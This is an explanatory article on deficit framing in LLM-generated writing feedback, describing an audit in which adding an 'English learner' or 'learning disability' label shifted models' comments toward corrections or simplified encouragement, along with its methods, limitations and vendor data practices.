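# Deficit framing in automated writing feedback for students with learning disabilities and English learners

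## What is deficit framing in writing feedback?

Deficit framing in automated writing feedback means treating a student's label, such as "learning disability" or "English learner", as evidence of limited ability, and setting lower aims for the student because of it. Automated writing feedback is comments on a student's text generated by software. The software is now usually a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt.

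Suppose an eighth-grader, arguing against compulsory volunteering, writes this:

> I think comunity service should not be required because students already have homework and practice and some of them have to watch their little brothers after school so they would not have any time left.

Three possible comments on it:

- "The correct spelling is 'community'."
- "Great start! Let's try splitting this into shorter sentences so it's easier to follow."
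- "Consider adding evidence that students are short of time, such as how many hours homework takes in a normal week."

The sentence and the comments are invented examples, but Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) collected very similar comments from four LLMs in an experiment at Stanford University for their paper *Marked Pedagogies*.

The writer misspells a word, writes a run-on sentence, and offers no evidence that students lack time, so all three comments are fair. But each suits a different kind of writer. The spelling correction suits someone who has trouble with English, and it leaves open whether that person has anything to argue. The request for shorter sentences suits someone who cannot manage a long one and needs encouragement. The request for evidence suits someone who has an argument and could improve it. Receiving only one of these kinds of comment all year would shape a student's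 idea of what writing is and how good at it they could become.

None of the three is deficit framing in itself. Feedback must meet two conditions to count as deficit framing. First, the judgement of ability must come from the label. A tool meets this condition if it comments on spelling because a teacher typed "English learner" into a box, but not if it does so because the essay contains forty misspellings. Second, the feedback must expect less of the student. A tool that used the label to explain the same criticism more clearly would be adapting its feedback while holding the student to the same standard.

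Feedback can ignore a label such as a diagnosed reading disorder because the essay is much better evidence of how a student spells, and of whether the student can argue, than any group average. This holds even though a student with that diagnosis probably does misspell more words than average.

### From deficit thinking to deficit framing

Education researchers were debating deficit thinking among human educators long before chatbots existed. In the edited volume *The Evolution of Deficit Thinking*, Valencia (1997) attacked the idea that students, particularly minority students from low-income homes, fail at school because they have "alleged internal deficiencies (such as cognitive and/or motivational limitations)" and because their families prepare them badly. Skrla and Scheurich, who quote this wording in *Displacing Deficit Thinking*, add that Valencia thought this was the main way US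 educators explained the failure of poor children and children of colour. Valencia objected that educators located the cause in the child and the family, and so had no need to look for it in the school.

Others have since applied the idea to students with learning disabilities and English learners. Achievement Network's *What is deficit mindset in education?* includes students with learning and attention differences among those whom deficit thinking harms, and gives the example of a teacher who thinks "Kids who don't speak English at home can't handle complex texts." This example is closer to deficit framing than to Valencia's original subject, which was how people explain failure after it happens. The teacher is predicting what students can't do, and will presumably choose easier texts as a result. Like the teacher, a feedback tool isn't explaining a past failure. It has only an essay and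 perhaps a label for the student, and any harm would come from what its feedback then has the student do.

Schools cannot help with a difficulty that nobody has identified, and much of US education law rests on this idea. *Instructing English Learners* traces the right of English learners to receive language instruction at school to the Supreme Court's decision in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). A school can hardly honour that right without finding out who its English learners are. For disabled students, the main statute is the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), which dates from 1975 and promises eligible children a free and appropriate public education. The U.S. Department of Education's *2025 Annual Report to Congress on the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act* reports that 3.6 million children received services under the law in 1976 and over 8 million in 2024. A parent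 who spent two years getting a child assessed may find it perverse to suggest that labels are the problem.

Arguing against labels may also sound badly timed. Modan (2026) reported in *Trump administration* that in October 2026 the federal departments of Education and Justice declared seven guidance documents "not enforceable" and said they would no longer rely on them in enforcing civil rights law. The documents included material meant to make schooling more accessible to English learners. The notice concerns only guidance and leaves the statutes in place. Still, anyone who argues against labels should recognize how easily the argument could become one against the help that comes with them.

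The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In *Deficit Thinking in Schools Is a Social Justice Issue*, Reed grants that a learning disability may well be part of why a student misbehaves, but worries that the diagnosis then determines how adults treat the student and what they expect. Tan and colleagues criticize the models, but they also say that adjusting one's teaching to the student is "not inherently undesirable" and may be better than blindness to differences. They want the adjustment to be explicit so that somebody can be held to account for it. Special educators make a similar distinction between accommodations, which change how a student reaches a goal, and modifications, which change the goal itself.

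Teachers can also state a need without a label. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach and avoids giving it background on particular students. She might instead tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences for a short answer and that the goal is four to five. This is more useful than "learning disability" would be because it describes the student's writing and sets a goal above the student's current performance.

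### Who carries the labels

An English learner (EL) is a student whom a school has classified as still acquiring English; some sources write ELL, for English language learner. States classify students using a screening test of English proficiency, according to Migration Policy Institute's *English Learners and Children of Immigrants by U.S. State*. The official purpose is to give these students language support so that they can reach the same academic standards "expected of all students" (National Center for Education Statistics, *English Learners in Public Schools*, 2024).

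That publication reported 5.3 million English learners in fall 2021, or 10.6 percent of public school students, up from 4.6 million ten years earlier. The federal series has no newer figure. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Report on the Condition of Education 2025* (2026) updated thirteen indicators, but neither English learners nor disability was among them. The share ranges from 0.8 percent in West Virginia to 20.2 percent in Texas. It also falls with age, from 14.7 percent of kindergarteners to 9.0 percent of eighth-graders and 6.1 percent of twelfth-graders, which is consistent with students becoming proficient and losing the label.

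English learners are a more varied group than the name suggests. Most are US-born, according to *K-12 Education*, a report from GAO, Congress's auditing arm. About three-quarters speak Spanish at home. The third most common home language, after Spanish and Arabic, is English, perhaps because some of these students live in multilingual households. Given only the label "English learner," an LLM cannot determine a student's birthplace or home language, or whether the student started English last spring or is one test away from losing the classification.

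A learning disability (LD) is a specific difficulty in reading, writing or mathematics, such as dyslexia, that is distinct from low general intelligence. *Students With Disabilities* (2024), from the National Center for Education Statistics, defines the federal term "specific learning disability" as a disorder in the basic psychological processes involved in understanding or using language. It can affect listening, thinking, speaking, reading, writing, spelling or calculation. Intellectual disability is a separate and much smaller category in the same statistics. A diagnosis alone does not qualify a student for services under IDEA. A team of professionals must also find that the disability harms academic performance and that the student needs special education, so some students with dyslexia will be missing from the counts.

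The Advocacy Institute's *Number of IDEA-eligible Students Increases 3 Percent in 2024; Tops 8 Million*, an analysis of federal data by a disability nonprofit, counts 7,590,772 school-age students in special education in 2024. A third of them have a specific learning disability, according to Disability Scoop's *Special Ed Enrollment Tops 8 Million Nationwide* (2026). That is roughly 2.5 million students.

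In fall 2022, 76 percent of students with specific learning disabilities spent at least four-fifths of the school day in general classes, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. Of those who left school in 2021–22, 5 percent received an alternative certificate instead of a regular diploma, the lowest share of any disability group. Most are writing the same essays as their classmates and working towards the same diploma. Feedback with lower aims would prepare them for a standard their schools do not apply.

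Some students are classified as both English learners and learning-disabled. In fall 2021, 832,200 English learners had a disability. They made up 15.8 percent of all English learners, while 14.7 percent of all public school students had a disability. The count of 832,200 includes every kind of disability, so the number with learning disabilities must be smaller.

### Form and argument

Form-level feedback covers spelling, grammar, word choice and sentence structure, while argument-level feedback covers claims, evidence, reasoning, counterarguments and organisation. In the example at the start, the request for evidence is argument-level. The spelling correction and the request for shorter sentences are both form-level, although one is curt and the other friendly.

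The line between form and reasoning is not always sharp. To split the volunteering sentence in two, the writer would have to decide whether homework or childcare is the main reason, which is partly a matter of reasoning. A single comment can also address both. One that Tan and colleagues quote calls "item" a vague word, suggests "policy" or "initiative", and then tells the student to explain how community service makes a neighbourhood feel safer. But the distinction holds well enough for most comments, and it matters because a student can act on every form-level comment without improving the essay's argument.

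### How a tool produces a comment

Software was judging student essays decades before LLMs. Project Essay Grade, which the psychologist Ellis Page began in the 1960s, measured surface features such as length and punctuation and combined them in a formula that imitated human graders. Later programs, among them the Educational Testing Service's e-rater, analysed grammar and structure in more detail, and classroom products could pair a score with stored messages: the program detected a likely run-on sentence, and the student saw the standard advice about run-on sentences. These systems had little grip on whether an argument was any good. They did have one property that is interesting in hindsight. Unless a programmer had written the student's label into the rules or the formula, typing it in could change nothing. (This did not make them fair. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research that found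 racialised responses in machine-learning feedback systems from before the current generation.)

An LLM-based tool sends the model the essay and a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language, instead of using stored messages. Tan and colleagues used a prompt that described the model as a middle school English teacher, supplied the assignment and the student's text, and requested comments that would "best address the student's needs". The model returned excerpts from the essay with a comment on each. A prompt like this with no information about the student is a baseline prompt. Appending a sentence such as "The student has a learning disability designation" adds a label.

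The model then generates its comment piece by piece, and everything in the prompt can influence every piece. Any link it makes between "learning disability" and "shorter sentences" comes from training, not from a line of code, and nobody at the school or the software company need have intended it. A teacher who read the appended sentence and looked at the essay might decide that the label has no bearing on this paragraph. Sparks notes that an LLM does not filter in this way and treats whatever is in the prompt as relevant to the task.

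Teachers may never see the prompt. US school districts are trying out products such as Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo, which offer feedback at the click of a button. Tan and colleagues note that most platforms do not disclose how they prompt their models. A model can also receive student details from the school's records if the district has connected the two systems.

### Three patterns, and one that only looks like them

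Deficit framing could take several forms in a comment, and it helps to distinguish them because a test for one will miss the others.

The request for shorter sentences is an example of simplification. Simplification can mean that the comment itself uses easier words, which might help a student who reads slowly, or that it pushes the student to write something easier, which lowers expectations. An LLM can do both in the same comment, and the helpful wording then makes the lowered expectations harder to spot.

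Softened criticism is criticism that the tool reduces, leaves out or cushions with praise. Researchers first observed it in human teachers. Tan and colleagues summarise studies in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students too much praise and held back substantive criticism for fear of appearing racist. Researchers call the excess praise positive feedback bias and the missing criticism feedback withholding bias. Both terms describe patterns in how groups are treated, so no single comment can prove either bias. "Great start!" can be a reasonable comment on an essay, and it is evidence of bias only if the same essay gets less praise, or more criticism, when it is attributed to a different student.

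The last pattern is attention to form over argument. Each comment may be correct, but the student gets a spelling correction for "community" and no comment that the claim about time needs support. Such feedback can be blunt, with no false praise or baby talk, so a researcher who measured only praise would judge it unbiased. Tan and colleagues found this corrective style mainly under the English learner label, and the simplified, cheerful style under the learning disability label.

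Polite wording is the easiest part of feedback to misjudge, because a gentle comment can still contain the full criticism. "Consider adding evidence" is a hedged suggestion, meaning advice phrased as an option. It tells the student that evidence is missing but leaves the choice of what to do to the student. Tan and colleagues read such hedges as a sign of respect for the student's agency, and found "consider" more often in comments to students with no label than in comments to those with an EL or LD label. Anyone who counted gentle words as a sign of low expectations would get that result backwards. A better check is to remove the courtesy from a comment and see what remains, which is "add evidence" for the comment above and nothing for "Great job sharing your opinion!"

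## Does the feedback change when only the student's label changes?

The feedback did change, at least in the four models that Tan and colleagues tested. On the same essays, the models made more corrections when the student was labeled an English learner, and wrote simpler, more cheerful comments when the student was labeled as having a learning disability. It is less clear whether the feedback got worse, and if so by how much, or whether current models would do the same.

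The experiment is a counterfactual audit, which changes only the student's label, keeps the task the same and compares the outputs. Feedback from real classrooms could not answer the question, because a teacher who writes more about grammar on English learners' essays may simply be finding more grammar mistakes. Submitting the same essay under two descriptions rules out that explanation. An audit is therefore well suited to testing the first condition for deficit framing, that the judgement of ability comes from the label. It is much less suited to testing the second, that the feedback reflects lower expectations of the student, and most of the doubts about this experiment concern that condition.

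### The essays, the models and the prompts

Tan and colleagues took 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders from PERSUADE, a large public collection of student writing. Half were letters to a principal about whether the school should require community service. For the other half, students read an article about a landform on Mars that looks like a face, then wrote as NASA scientists trying to convince someone that aliens had not built it. Students can argue about community service from personal experience, but the Mars essay needs evidence from the article, so the two assignments call for rather different comments.

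The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B from Meta, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. According to Sparks, these models commonly underlie classroom products such as MagicSchool and School AI. The researchers used the default settings, including a "temperature" of 1.0, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, so its comments vary somewhat each time it receives the same prompt.

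The researchers added one sentence to the baseline prompt, which asked for inline feedback that would "best address the student's needs". The added sentence was either "The student has an English language learner designation" or "The student has a learning disability designation." They did not specify the student's level of English or the kind of disability, and they gave no instructions for using the information.

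Tan and colleagues also tried labels for race, gender, achievement and motivation, for a total of thirteen versions of the prompt. They ran every essay through every model with every version, which produced 2,400 sets of comments for each.

### Finding the words that come with a label

Tan and colleagues had a program compare word counts before they interpreted the words, because someone who reads thousands of comments looking for condescension will probably find some. They adapted a method called Marked Words from *Marked Personas*. In that paper, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had LLMs describe imaginary people and looked for the words that set one social group apart from the "unmarked" default. Linguists call a category unmarked when people treat it as normal and leave it unnamed. For the English learner and learning disability labels, the unmarked default was the feedback from the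 baseline prompt.

The statistics come from an older paper, *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), which looked for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in speeches about abortion. It found that the obvious calculations are unreliable. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's favours common words, so the top Democratic word was "to" and the top Republican word was "the". Dividing one rate by the other favours rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the figure was higher still, at 7.4, for "April", which has no obvious link to abortion.

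Their alternative starts from the odds of a word, meaning its uses divided by the number of all other words. Suppose, to invent an example, that "spelling" appears 90 times in 100,000 words of feedback with a label and 30 times in 100,000 words without it. The log-odds difference is

ln(90 / 99,910) − ln(30 / 99,970) ≈ 1.10

The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so a word three times as common *without* the label would score about −1.10.

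A z-score measures how large the difference is relative to chance variation. The variance of the estimate is roughly 1/90 + 1/30, or 0.044, so the standard error is 0.21. Dividing the log-odds difference of 1.10 by 0.21 gives a z-score of about 5.2, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. Had the counts been 9 and 3, the log-odds difference would still be 1.10, but z would be only 1.6. If a very common word appeared 5,060 times with the label and 5,000 times without it, the raw gap of 60 would be the same as for "spelling", but z would be about 0.6. Ranking words by z-score therefore keeps rare words from scoring high on their ratio alone, and common words from scoring high on their raw gap alone.

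The last ingredient is a prior, which works like a supply of imaginary word counts added to both sides before the calculation. With *y* for the uses of a word, *n* for the total number of words, *a* for the imaginary uses of that word and *A* for all the imaginary words, each side's odds become

(*y* + *a*) / (*n* + *A* − *y* − *a*)

Without a prior, a word that appears three times in one collection and never in the other has an infinite odds ratio. Tan and colleagues built their prior from the pooled word counts of the two collections, so each word receives imaginary uses in proportion to how common it is overall. If the prior were as large as one collection, "spelling" would gain 60 uses in each, bringing its counts to 150 and 90. The log-odds difference would shrink to 0.51, and z would fall to 3.8. The prior makes the method more cautious, but a solid difference is still detectable.

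Tan and colleagues ran this calculation separately for each model and kept words that occurred at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. That threshold is lenient for testing a whole vocabulary, since about fifty words in a thousand would pass by chance. The later steps were stricter. The researchers dropped function words and topic words such as "alien" and "principal", merged near-synonyms, kept only words that passed in more than one model, and took the twenty with the highest scores. They then discussed each word until they agreed on whether it concerned the content of the feedback, judged the writing, or set the tone towards the student.

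### Corrections for English learners, encouragement for learning disabilities

Grouped by meaning instead of by score, the words are these:

| | English learner label | Learning disability label |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent than with no label | spelling, vocabulary, verb, tense, plural, apostrophe, contraction, word, form, formal, language, English, sound; correct, mistake, clearer; should, remember, instead, understand | shorter, simpler, easier, clearer, long, break down, follow, understand, reader; check, catch, careful; let's, we, you, try, help, remember; great, start |
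| Less frequent than with no label | claim, evidence, reasoning, counterargument, argument, support, point, detail, statement, specific, explain; strong, strengthen, potential, benefit; consider, how, provide, focus, address | argument, reasoning, analysis, support, statement, specific; vague, abrupt, compelling; consider, seems, feel, directly; rephrasing, revising, formal, how, providing, benefit, address |

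When the student was labelled an English learner, words about grammar became more common in the feedback. One comment from GPT-3.5 reads, in full, "The correct spelling is 'technology'." GPT-4o reminded a student to capitalise "I" and added that this was "an important rule in English grammar". The words that became rarer include most of those used to comment on an argument. With no label, GPT-4o produced comments such as "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim."

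Feedback under the learning disability label also focused on sentences, but more on their length and difficulty than on their correctness. In one comment, GPT-4o praised the start of an argument, then suggested splitting a sentence into shorter ones, partly to help "readers who may struggle with longer sentences". Nobody had mentioned such readers, so the idea presumably came from the label, which described the writer.

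"Argument", "reasoning" and "analysis" became rarer under this label too, but "evidence", "claim" and "counterargument" are not among the twenty words that declined most, so the feedback seems to have kept more of its focus on argument than it did for English learners. "Great" became more common while "compelling", "vague" and "abrupt" became rarer, so the student got more general approval and fewer specific judgements, whether favourable or not.

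Five of the twenty words on the list for the English learner label ("should", "correct", "spelling", "remember" and "instead") are also on the list for students who do not meet academic standards. The lists for the learning disability and "unmotivated" labels share seven words, including "let's", "try", "we" and "great". Neither being an English learner nor having a learning disability makes a student weak or unmotivated, yet the feedback used some of the same wording. The overlap is only a rough guide, because Tan and colleagues compared low achievers with high achievers and unmotivated students with motivated ones, rather than comparing either group with the baseline.

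The paper shows softened criticism more clearly for the learning disability label than for the English learner label. Its abstract groups race, language and disability together as attributes that often attracted too much praise and too little substantive critique. But the discussion section includes learning-disabled students among those who received more praise and less constructive criticism, and leaves out English learners. The word lists support the discussion section, since no word of praise became typical of the English learner label, and "strong" and "potential" became rarer.

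"Consider", the usual opening of a hedged suggestion, tops the list of declining words for both labels. Feedback for students labeled English learners used "should", "remember" and "instead" more often, which are words typical of rules. Feedback for students labeled as having learning disabilities used more of "try" and "let's", which are friendly but still tell the student what to do next.

However, the word lists don't distinguish a change of tone from a change of subject. "Consider" usually introduces advice about content, and hardly anyone would write "consider capitalising 'I'". If a label reduces the number of comments about evidence, "consider" will appear less often, even if the remaining comments about evidence are as courteous as before. Counting hedges only within argument-level comments would separate the two effects.

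### How much of the feedback changes

The log-odds method identifies the words associated with a label, but a high z-score can reflect a small, very consistent change. To measure the size of the shift, Tan and colleagues calculated a "concentration", the percentage of all words in a set of comments that came from a list of twenty words typical of a label, again leaving out function words and topic words.

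The English learner words made up 4.9 percent of the feedback with no label and about 8.7 percent with the label, a rise of 3.8 percentage points. The learning disability words roughly doubled, from 3.3 percent to about 6.6 percent. In a set of comments with 200 countable words, the English learner words would go from about 10 to about 17, and the learning disability words from about 7 to about 13.

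These are moderate changes to a single student's feedback. Even when the label was present, more than nine-tenths of the counted words were not on the list, and a teacher glancing at one set of comments would have nothing to compare it with. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, also noted in its coverage of the experiment that the differences are hard to notice in one piece of feedback but plain across hundreds of essays.

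Tan and colleagues made these estimates with a regression that also controlled for each student's actual demographic characteristics, the human raters' score for the essay, the assignment and the model. The label was only one added sentence, but its effect on this aspect of the feedback was often about ten times as large as that of any true characteristic of the student or the essay, including the quality of the writing.

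Another experiment suggests that models respond rather weakly to the quality of the writing when they are told nothing about the student. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with the instructor of a university composition course. The study sorted comments into seven types, such as praise, mistakes and requests for elaboration, and divided the students at the median grade. The instructor praised the stronger students more (42 percent of comments, against 27 percent for the weaker students) and reminded the weaker students more often of what the assignment required (30 percent against 18). No model's comments differed significantly between the two groups on more than one type, and two models' comments did not differ significantly on any. Because there were several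 tests per model, a single significant difference could easily be due to chance.

The students in that experiment were older, there was only one instructor, and types of comment are a different measure from word shares, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But together the findings are awkward for anyone selling personalised feedback, because the models adjusted little to how well the student wrote, while those Tan and colleagues tested adjusted a good deal to a sentence about who the student was.

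### Would the same words turn up again?

Tan and colleagues checked whether their word lists depended on which essays they used by repeating the analysis with 100 essays, then 200, and so on. By 300 essays, about 90 percent of the top twenty words were statistically significant on average, and by 600 all of them were. The themes had also stabilized by 300 essays.

They then analysed the two assignments separately. For the labels concerning learning needs and motivation, 63 to 72 percent of the top words were the same for the community service letters and the Mars essays. For race and gender, the overlap was only 24 to 38 percent. This makes sense, since advice to mention one's family or community fits a letter about volunteering better than an essay about a rock formation, while spelling and sentence length come up whatever the topic. The check counted only exact matches, so it missed near-synonyms.

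The four models differed somewhat in vocabulary but showed the same themes, and the researchers pooled the models for the main results. They did not measure how much the strength of the effect varied between models, so a school choosing between tools built on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B could not use the paper to find out which one reacts more to a label.

The z-scores are probably somewhat inflated because the formula treats every word as an independent draw, while a comment that recommends a shorter sentence may well contain "shorter" twice. Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, faced a related problem when they compared models' answers to technical questions with and without a mention of the user's disability. Each question appeared many times in their data, and nearly half of the variation in their measure of lost content lay between questions. Treating every pair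 of answers as independent would have overstated the precision of their results, so they resampled whole questions instead. Tan and colleagues could have resampled whole essays in the same way.

This is very unlikely to overturn the main result. The rise in English learner words was about 27 times its standard error, and the rise in learning disability words was about 40 times. Even if the true standard errors were three times as large, both effects would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

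### Doubts about the inference

A more serious worry is that the test is circular. Tan and colleagues chose the words on each list because they were more common with the label, then tested on the same feedback whether they were more common with the label, so the answer was bound to be yes. To avoid this, Egami and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, recommend using one part of the data to discover what to measure and the other part to estimate the effect. Here that would mean finding the words in the feedback on 300 essays and calculating the concentration in the feedback on the remaining 300.

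The estimates would probably drop a little, because some words in any list of top scorers rank high only by chance in that sample. A large drop is unlikely, because the lists were already fairly stable at 300 essays and most of the words found on one assignment turned up again on the other, which is close to an independent test. The circularity is a reason to distrust the exact figures of 3.8 and 3.3 points, but it gives little reason to doubt that the feedback changed.

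Nobody rated the comments for quality, so it is unclear whether the feedback got worse. For example, an essay with no label might receive five comments about its argument. With the English learner label, it might receive the same five comments plus five spelling corrections, or five spelling corrections and nothing else. Both outcomes raise the share of words such as "spelling" and lower the share of words such as "evidence", but in the first the student loses nothing except perhaps some focus.

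Tan and colleagues write that attention to supposed language gaps came "at the expense of" comments on ideas and reasoning. They may well be right, but word shares cannot show this. The sample comments do not settle it either, because the researchers picked them to illustrate the top-ranked words. More direct evidence would be a count of argument-level comments per essay, or ratings from teachers who did not know which label the model had been given. Their name for the learning disability pattern, a pedagogy "of Lowered Expectations", is thus an interpretation. It is a reasonable reading of "shorter", "easier" and "simpler", though many writing teachers ask all students for clear, short sentences.

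For race, gender, achievement and motivation, the researchers compared each label with its counterpart, such as "White" or "motivated", as well as with the baseline. For English learners and learning disabilities they had only the baseline, so some of the effect might come from mentioning *anything* about the student. The other labels allow a rough estimate of how much. Describing the student as White raised the share of words typical of the "Black" label by 0.35 points, compared with 1.87 points for describing the student as Black. Describing the student as motivated raised the share of "unmotivated" words by 0.96 points, compared with 4.26 for "unmotivated" itself. In both cases the opposite label produced about a fifth of the effect. If something similar held for English learners and learning disabilities, most of the shift would still be due to the label's meaning. A prompt stating that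 the student is a fluent English speaker, or takes the bus to school, would have tested this properly.

The feedback has problems even without a label. More than a tenth of its counted words came from the list typical of low achievers, and Tan described this default feedback to The Hechinger Report as rather discouraging and focused on corrections. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Stanford group, found a similar focus on corrections in newer models. It compared comments by 61 experienced teachers with comments by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no information about the students. Direct corrections appeared in 56 percent of the models' comments and 25 percent of the teachers'. Requests for mechanical fixes, which need no new thinking from the student, appeared in 73 percent of the models' comments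 and 48 percent of the teachers'. The English learner label therefore adds to an existing focus on corrections, and a school that removes the label still gets feedback that teachers would find heavy on corrections.

The shift in feedback may not be a malfunction, because the models were arguably following instructions. The prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, and the added sentence supplied what looks like a need. A substitute teacher given the same two sentences would probably adjust the feedback too. The experiment does not show how the models would have responded to a label in a prompt that never mentioned needs.

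But the instruction does not explain why the feedback adapted this way. A model could have kept the request for a counterargument and explained the term, or offered the first half of a sentence for the student to finish. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, argues that people who use LLMs usually specify a task but not the values behind it, so the model supplies them. The prompt in the experiment also left its values unstated. It resembles what vendors advertise, since a product that promises personalised feedback has to give its model a similar instruction.

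Tan also writes that the models, unlike a teacher who decides case by case, apply their patterns "wholesale" to every student who shares a label. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it shows only an average shift over 600 essays, and the label could have made almost no difference to the feedback on some of them.

The labels had no connection with the students who wrote the essays. The researchers attached "English language learner designation" to all 600 essays, including those by fluent writers. Extra grammar advice is misplaced on a clean essay, but it might address real errors in an essay by an English learner. The regression adjusted for the students' real characteristics, but this does not show whether the label had a larger or smaller effect on essays by students who actually carry it. Tan and colleagues also tested each label alone, so the experiment does not show how feedback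 would change for the hundreds of thousands of English learners who also have a disability.

### Newer models

The four models are old by the standards of late 2026. Sparks noted in June that the experiment did not include the newest systems of the time, such as ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer ones have since replaced those. No one seems to have replicated the experiment with English learner or learning disability labels.

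The nearest substitute is a study of gender, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025). The researchers asked six models for feedback on 600 student essays, describing the author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school. They converted each piece of feedback into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the versions for the same essay. They also ran 300 essays again with the prompt unchanged and found that the feedback varied only a tiny amount by chance. The checks in *Marked Pedagogies* lack this useful safeguard.

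The effect of the stated gender varied widely across the six models. The shift between the male and female descriptions was more than one standard deviation in Llama-3-8B, about 0.6 standard deviations in GPT-4o mini and about 0.2 in GPT-5 mini. Du and colleagues detected no shift in Gemini 2.5 Pro or in two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The two most sensitive models are closely related to models that Tan and colleagues used, so the Tan experiment quite possibly overstates how much a label would change a current model's feedback.

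Gender is an easier case, though, because it gives a model no reason to change its advice about an essay, and developers have worked on gender bias for years. A learning disability or a second language can justify some changes, such as rewording an explanation. A model could pass the gender test and still respond to the label "English learner" with a list of spelling corrections. Tan and colleagues expect the problem to outlast general improvements in the models, because nobody has specified how a model should respond to such students or trained it to do so. The essays are public and the paper prints the prompts, so anyone could test this by repeating the baseline, English learner and learning disability conditions on a current model, which would take 1,800 requests.

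## What happens when the tool is not told the label?

A feedback tool can respond to a student's learning disability or English learner status even when the teacher doesn't mention it. A school can connect its records to the tool, and a student's name or writing can give the model hints. Teachers may rarely mention a student's status, though nobody seems to have published a count. If they rarely do, the changes that Tan and colleagues found when they added a sentence stating it to the prompt would affect few real students.

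Some vendors advertise their use of school records, though it is hard to find out what goes into the prompt for a particular essay. Experiments show that models react to indirect hints, but most of these experiments concern race, social class or general fluency in English. Very little is known about how models react to hints of a learning disability.

### School records

The clearest case is Solara, an AI platform for schools. In *Panorama Solara*, Panorama Education advertises it as AI "connected to your student data". Its listed features include instant feedback on assignments and scaffolding (temporary support, such as a sentence starter) for English learners and special education "based on student history and holistic data". When the company announced a version that comments on student writing, it promised that this version would use the same kind of data to recommend scaffolds "without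 compromising rigor".

Solara can also accept a student's individualised education program (IEP), the written plan of goals and services that US law requires for each student in special education. Panorama Education's *AI in Special Education* quotes an educator who describes uploading an IEP to get suggested interventions. Solara runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic's case study of the platform calls the use of detailed student information the "true value" of such models in education, so a label that reaches the model through an IEP is part of the service the school pays for.

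It is less clear whether the records affect the comments on an essay or only the separate recommendations to the teacher. The results for labels alone also don't apply directly to an IEP. A good IEP might show that a student reads slowly but argues well, but it might also contain several pages of information that lower the model's estimate of what the student can do.

Other companies collect the information without any sign that it enters a prompt. McGraw Hill's *Achieve3000 Literacy Privacy Policy* allows the company to collect IEP information if a student, teacher or school provides it. Another education company's *Privacy Policy* gives the example of a district that supplies English learner status with its class lists so that it can compare reading results and adapt instruction. But a company can hold a student's records without giving them to the model. According to McGraw Hill's *Writing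 Assistant Disclosure*, its writing tool, built on GPT-4.1, has no access to user data and bases its feedback on the assignment's text and rubric. Fiveable's *School Data Privacy* similarly describes sending the model the student's essay and the scoring rubric. These two disclosures take about a sentence each, so vendors have little excuse for claiming that a prompt's contents are too complicated to explain.

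MagicSchool, one of the better-known classroom products, can connect to Google Classroom, which many schools use to set and collect work. According to MagicSchool's *Privacy policy* (2026), its writing feedback feature may read information about the course and assignment, data about the submission, and the student's file there. For children's accounts, the *Notice of Magic School's Practices Relating to Children's Online Privacy* lists the student's name and, if the school uses single sign-on, an email address, grade level and school ID. Neither list includes disability or English learner status, which supports the objection that the tool usually isn't given this information. However, the privacy policy doesn't cover data that MagicSchool handles on behalf of a school or district, which is governed by separate agreements. A parent who wanted a full answer would have to ask the district.

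Khan Academy promises in *How is my child's privacy and security protected* that it does not share names or personal information with the providers of the models behind Khanmigo, its AI assistant. This should stop a model from reacting to a name on the account, but it may not if a student writes "I have dyslexia" in the chat.

Lena Phalen, one of the researchers behind the label experiment, told Sparks that researchers don't know what student information these tools can reach once a school has connected them to its other systems. Vendors' privacy documents don't resolve this uncertainty, because they mainly explain what a company collects, keeps and shares. A parent worried about deficit framing needs to know which facts about the child the model was given when it wrote the comment.

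### Details that teachers add

MagicSchool asks users not to enter sensitive information, such as health or ethnic origin, and its *AI Data Privacy* describes reminders inside the product not to upload personally identifiable information. This is sensible privacy advice, but it does little to keep labels out of prompts. "This student has dyslexia" does not identify anyone if the teacher leaves out the name, and MagicSchool's examples of sensitive information do not include "English learner". A conscientious teacher could keep the label and believe that removing the name was enough.

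The same companies also give teachers reasons to describe a student's disability. Mian and Obinna (2025), two students at Georgetown University, examined tools that MagicSchool and Playground IEP market to Colorado schools. A teacher types a description of a student, and the tool produces a full IEP almost within seconds. What a teacher types into an IEP generator does not necessarily reach a feedback tool, but a teacher who has described a student's dyslexia to get a useful IEP may well do the same to get useful comments on an essay.

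Tan and colleagues make a similar point, citing survey evidence that teachers want AI tools to respond to students' identities. The work they cite concerns maths teachers, so it is only indirect evidence about what English teachers type when they ask for feedback on writing.

Vendors could measure how often labels appear in prompts. Brisk Teaching, whose product comments on student work in Google Docs, stores teachers' requests for feedback and the comments it generates, but not the essays. The company could count how many requests mention a disability or English learner status without revealing anything about a particular student. Without the essays, it could not use those records to check whether the comments were fair.

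### Names

Even without a label, most essays have a name at the top. Tan and colleagues generated feedback on their 600 essays again, but gave the models names associated with race and gender, such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, instead of descriptions. They then measured how much of the feedback's wording appeared in the word lists they had already compiled for each label.

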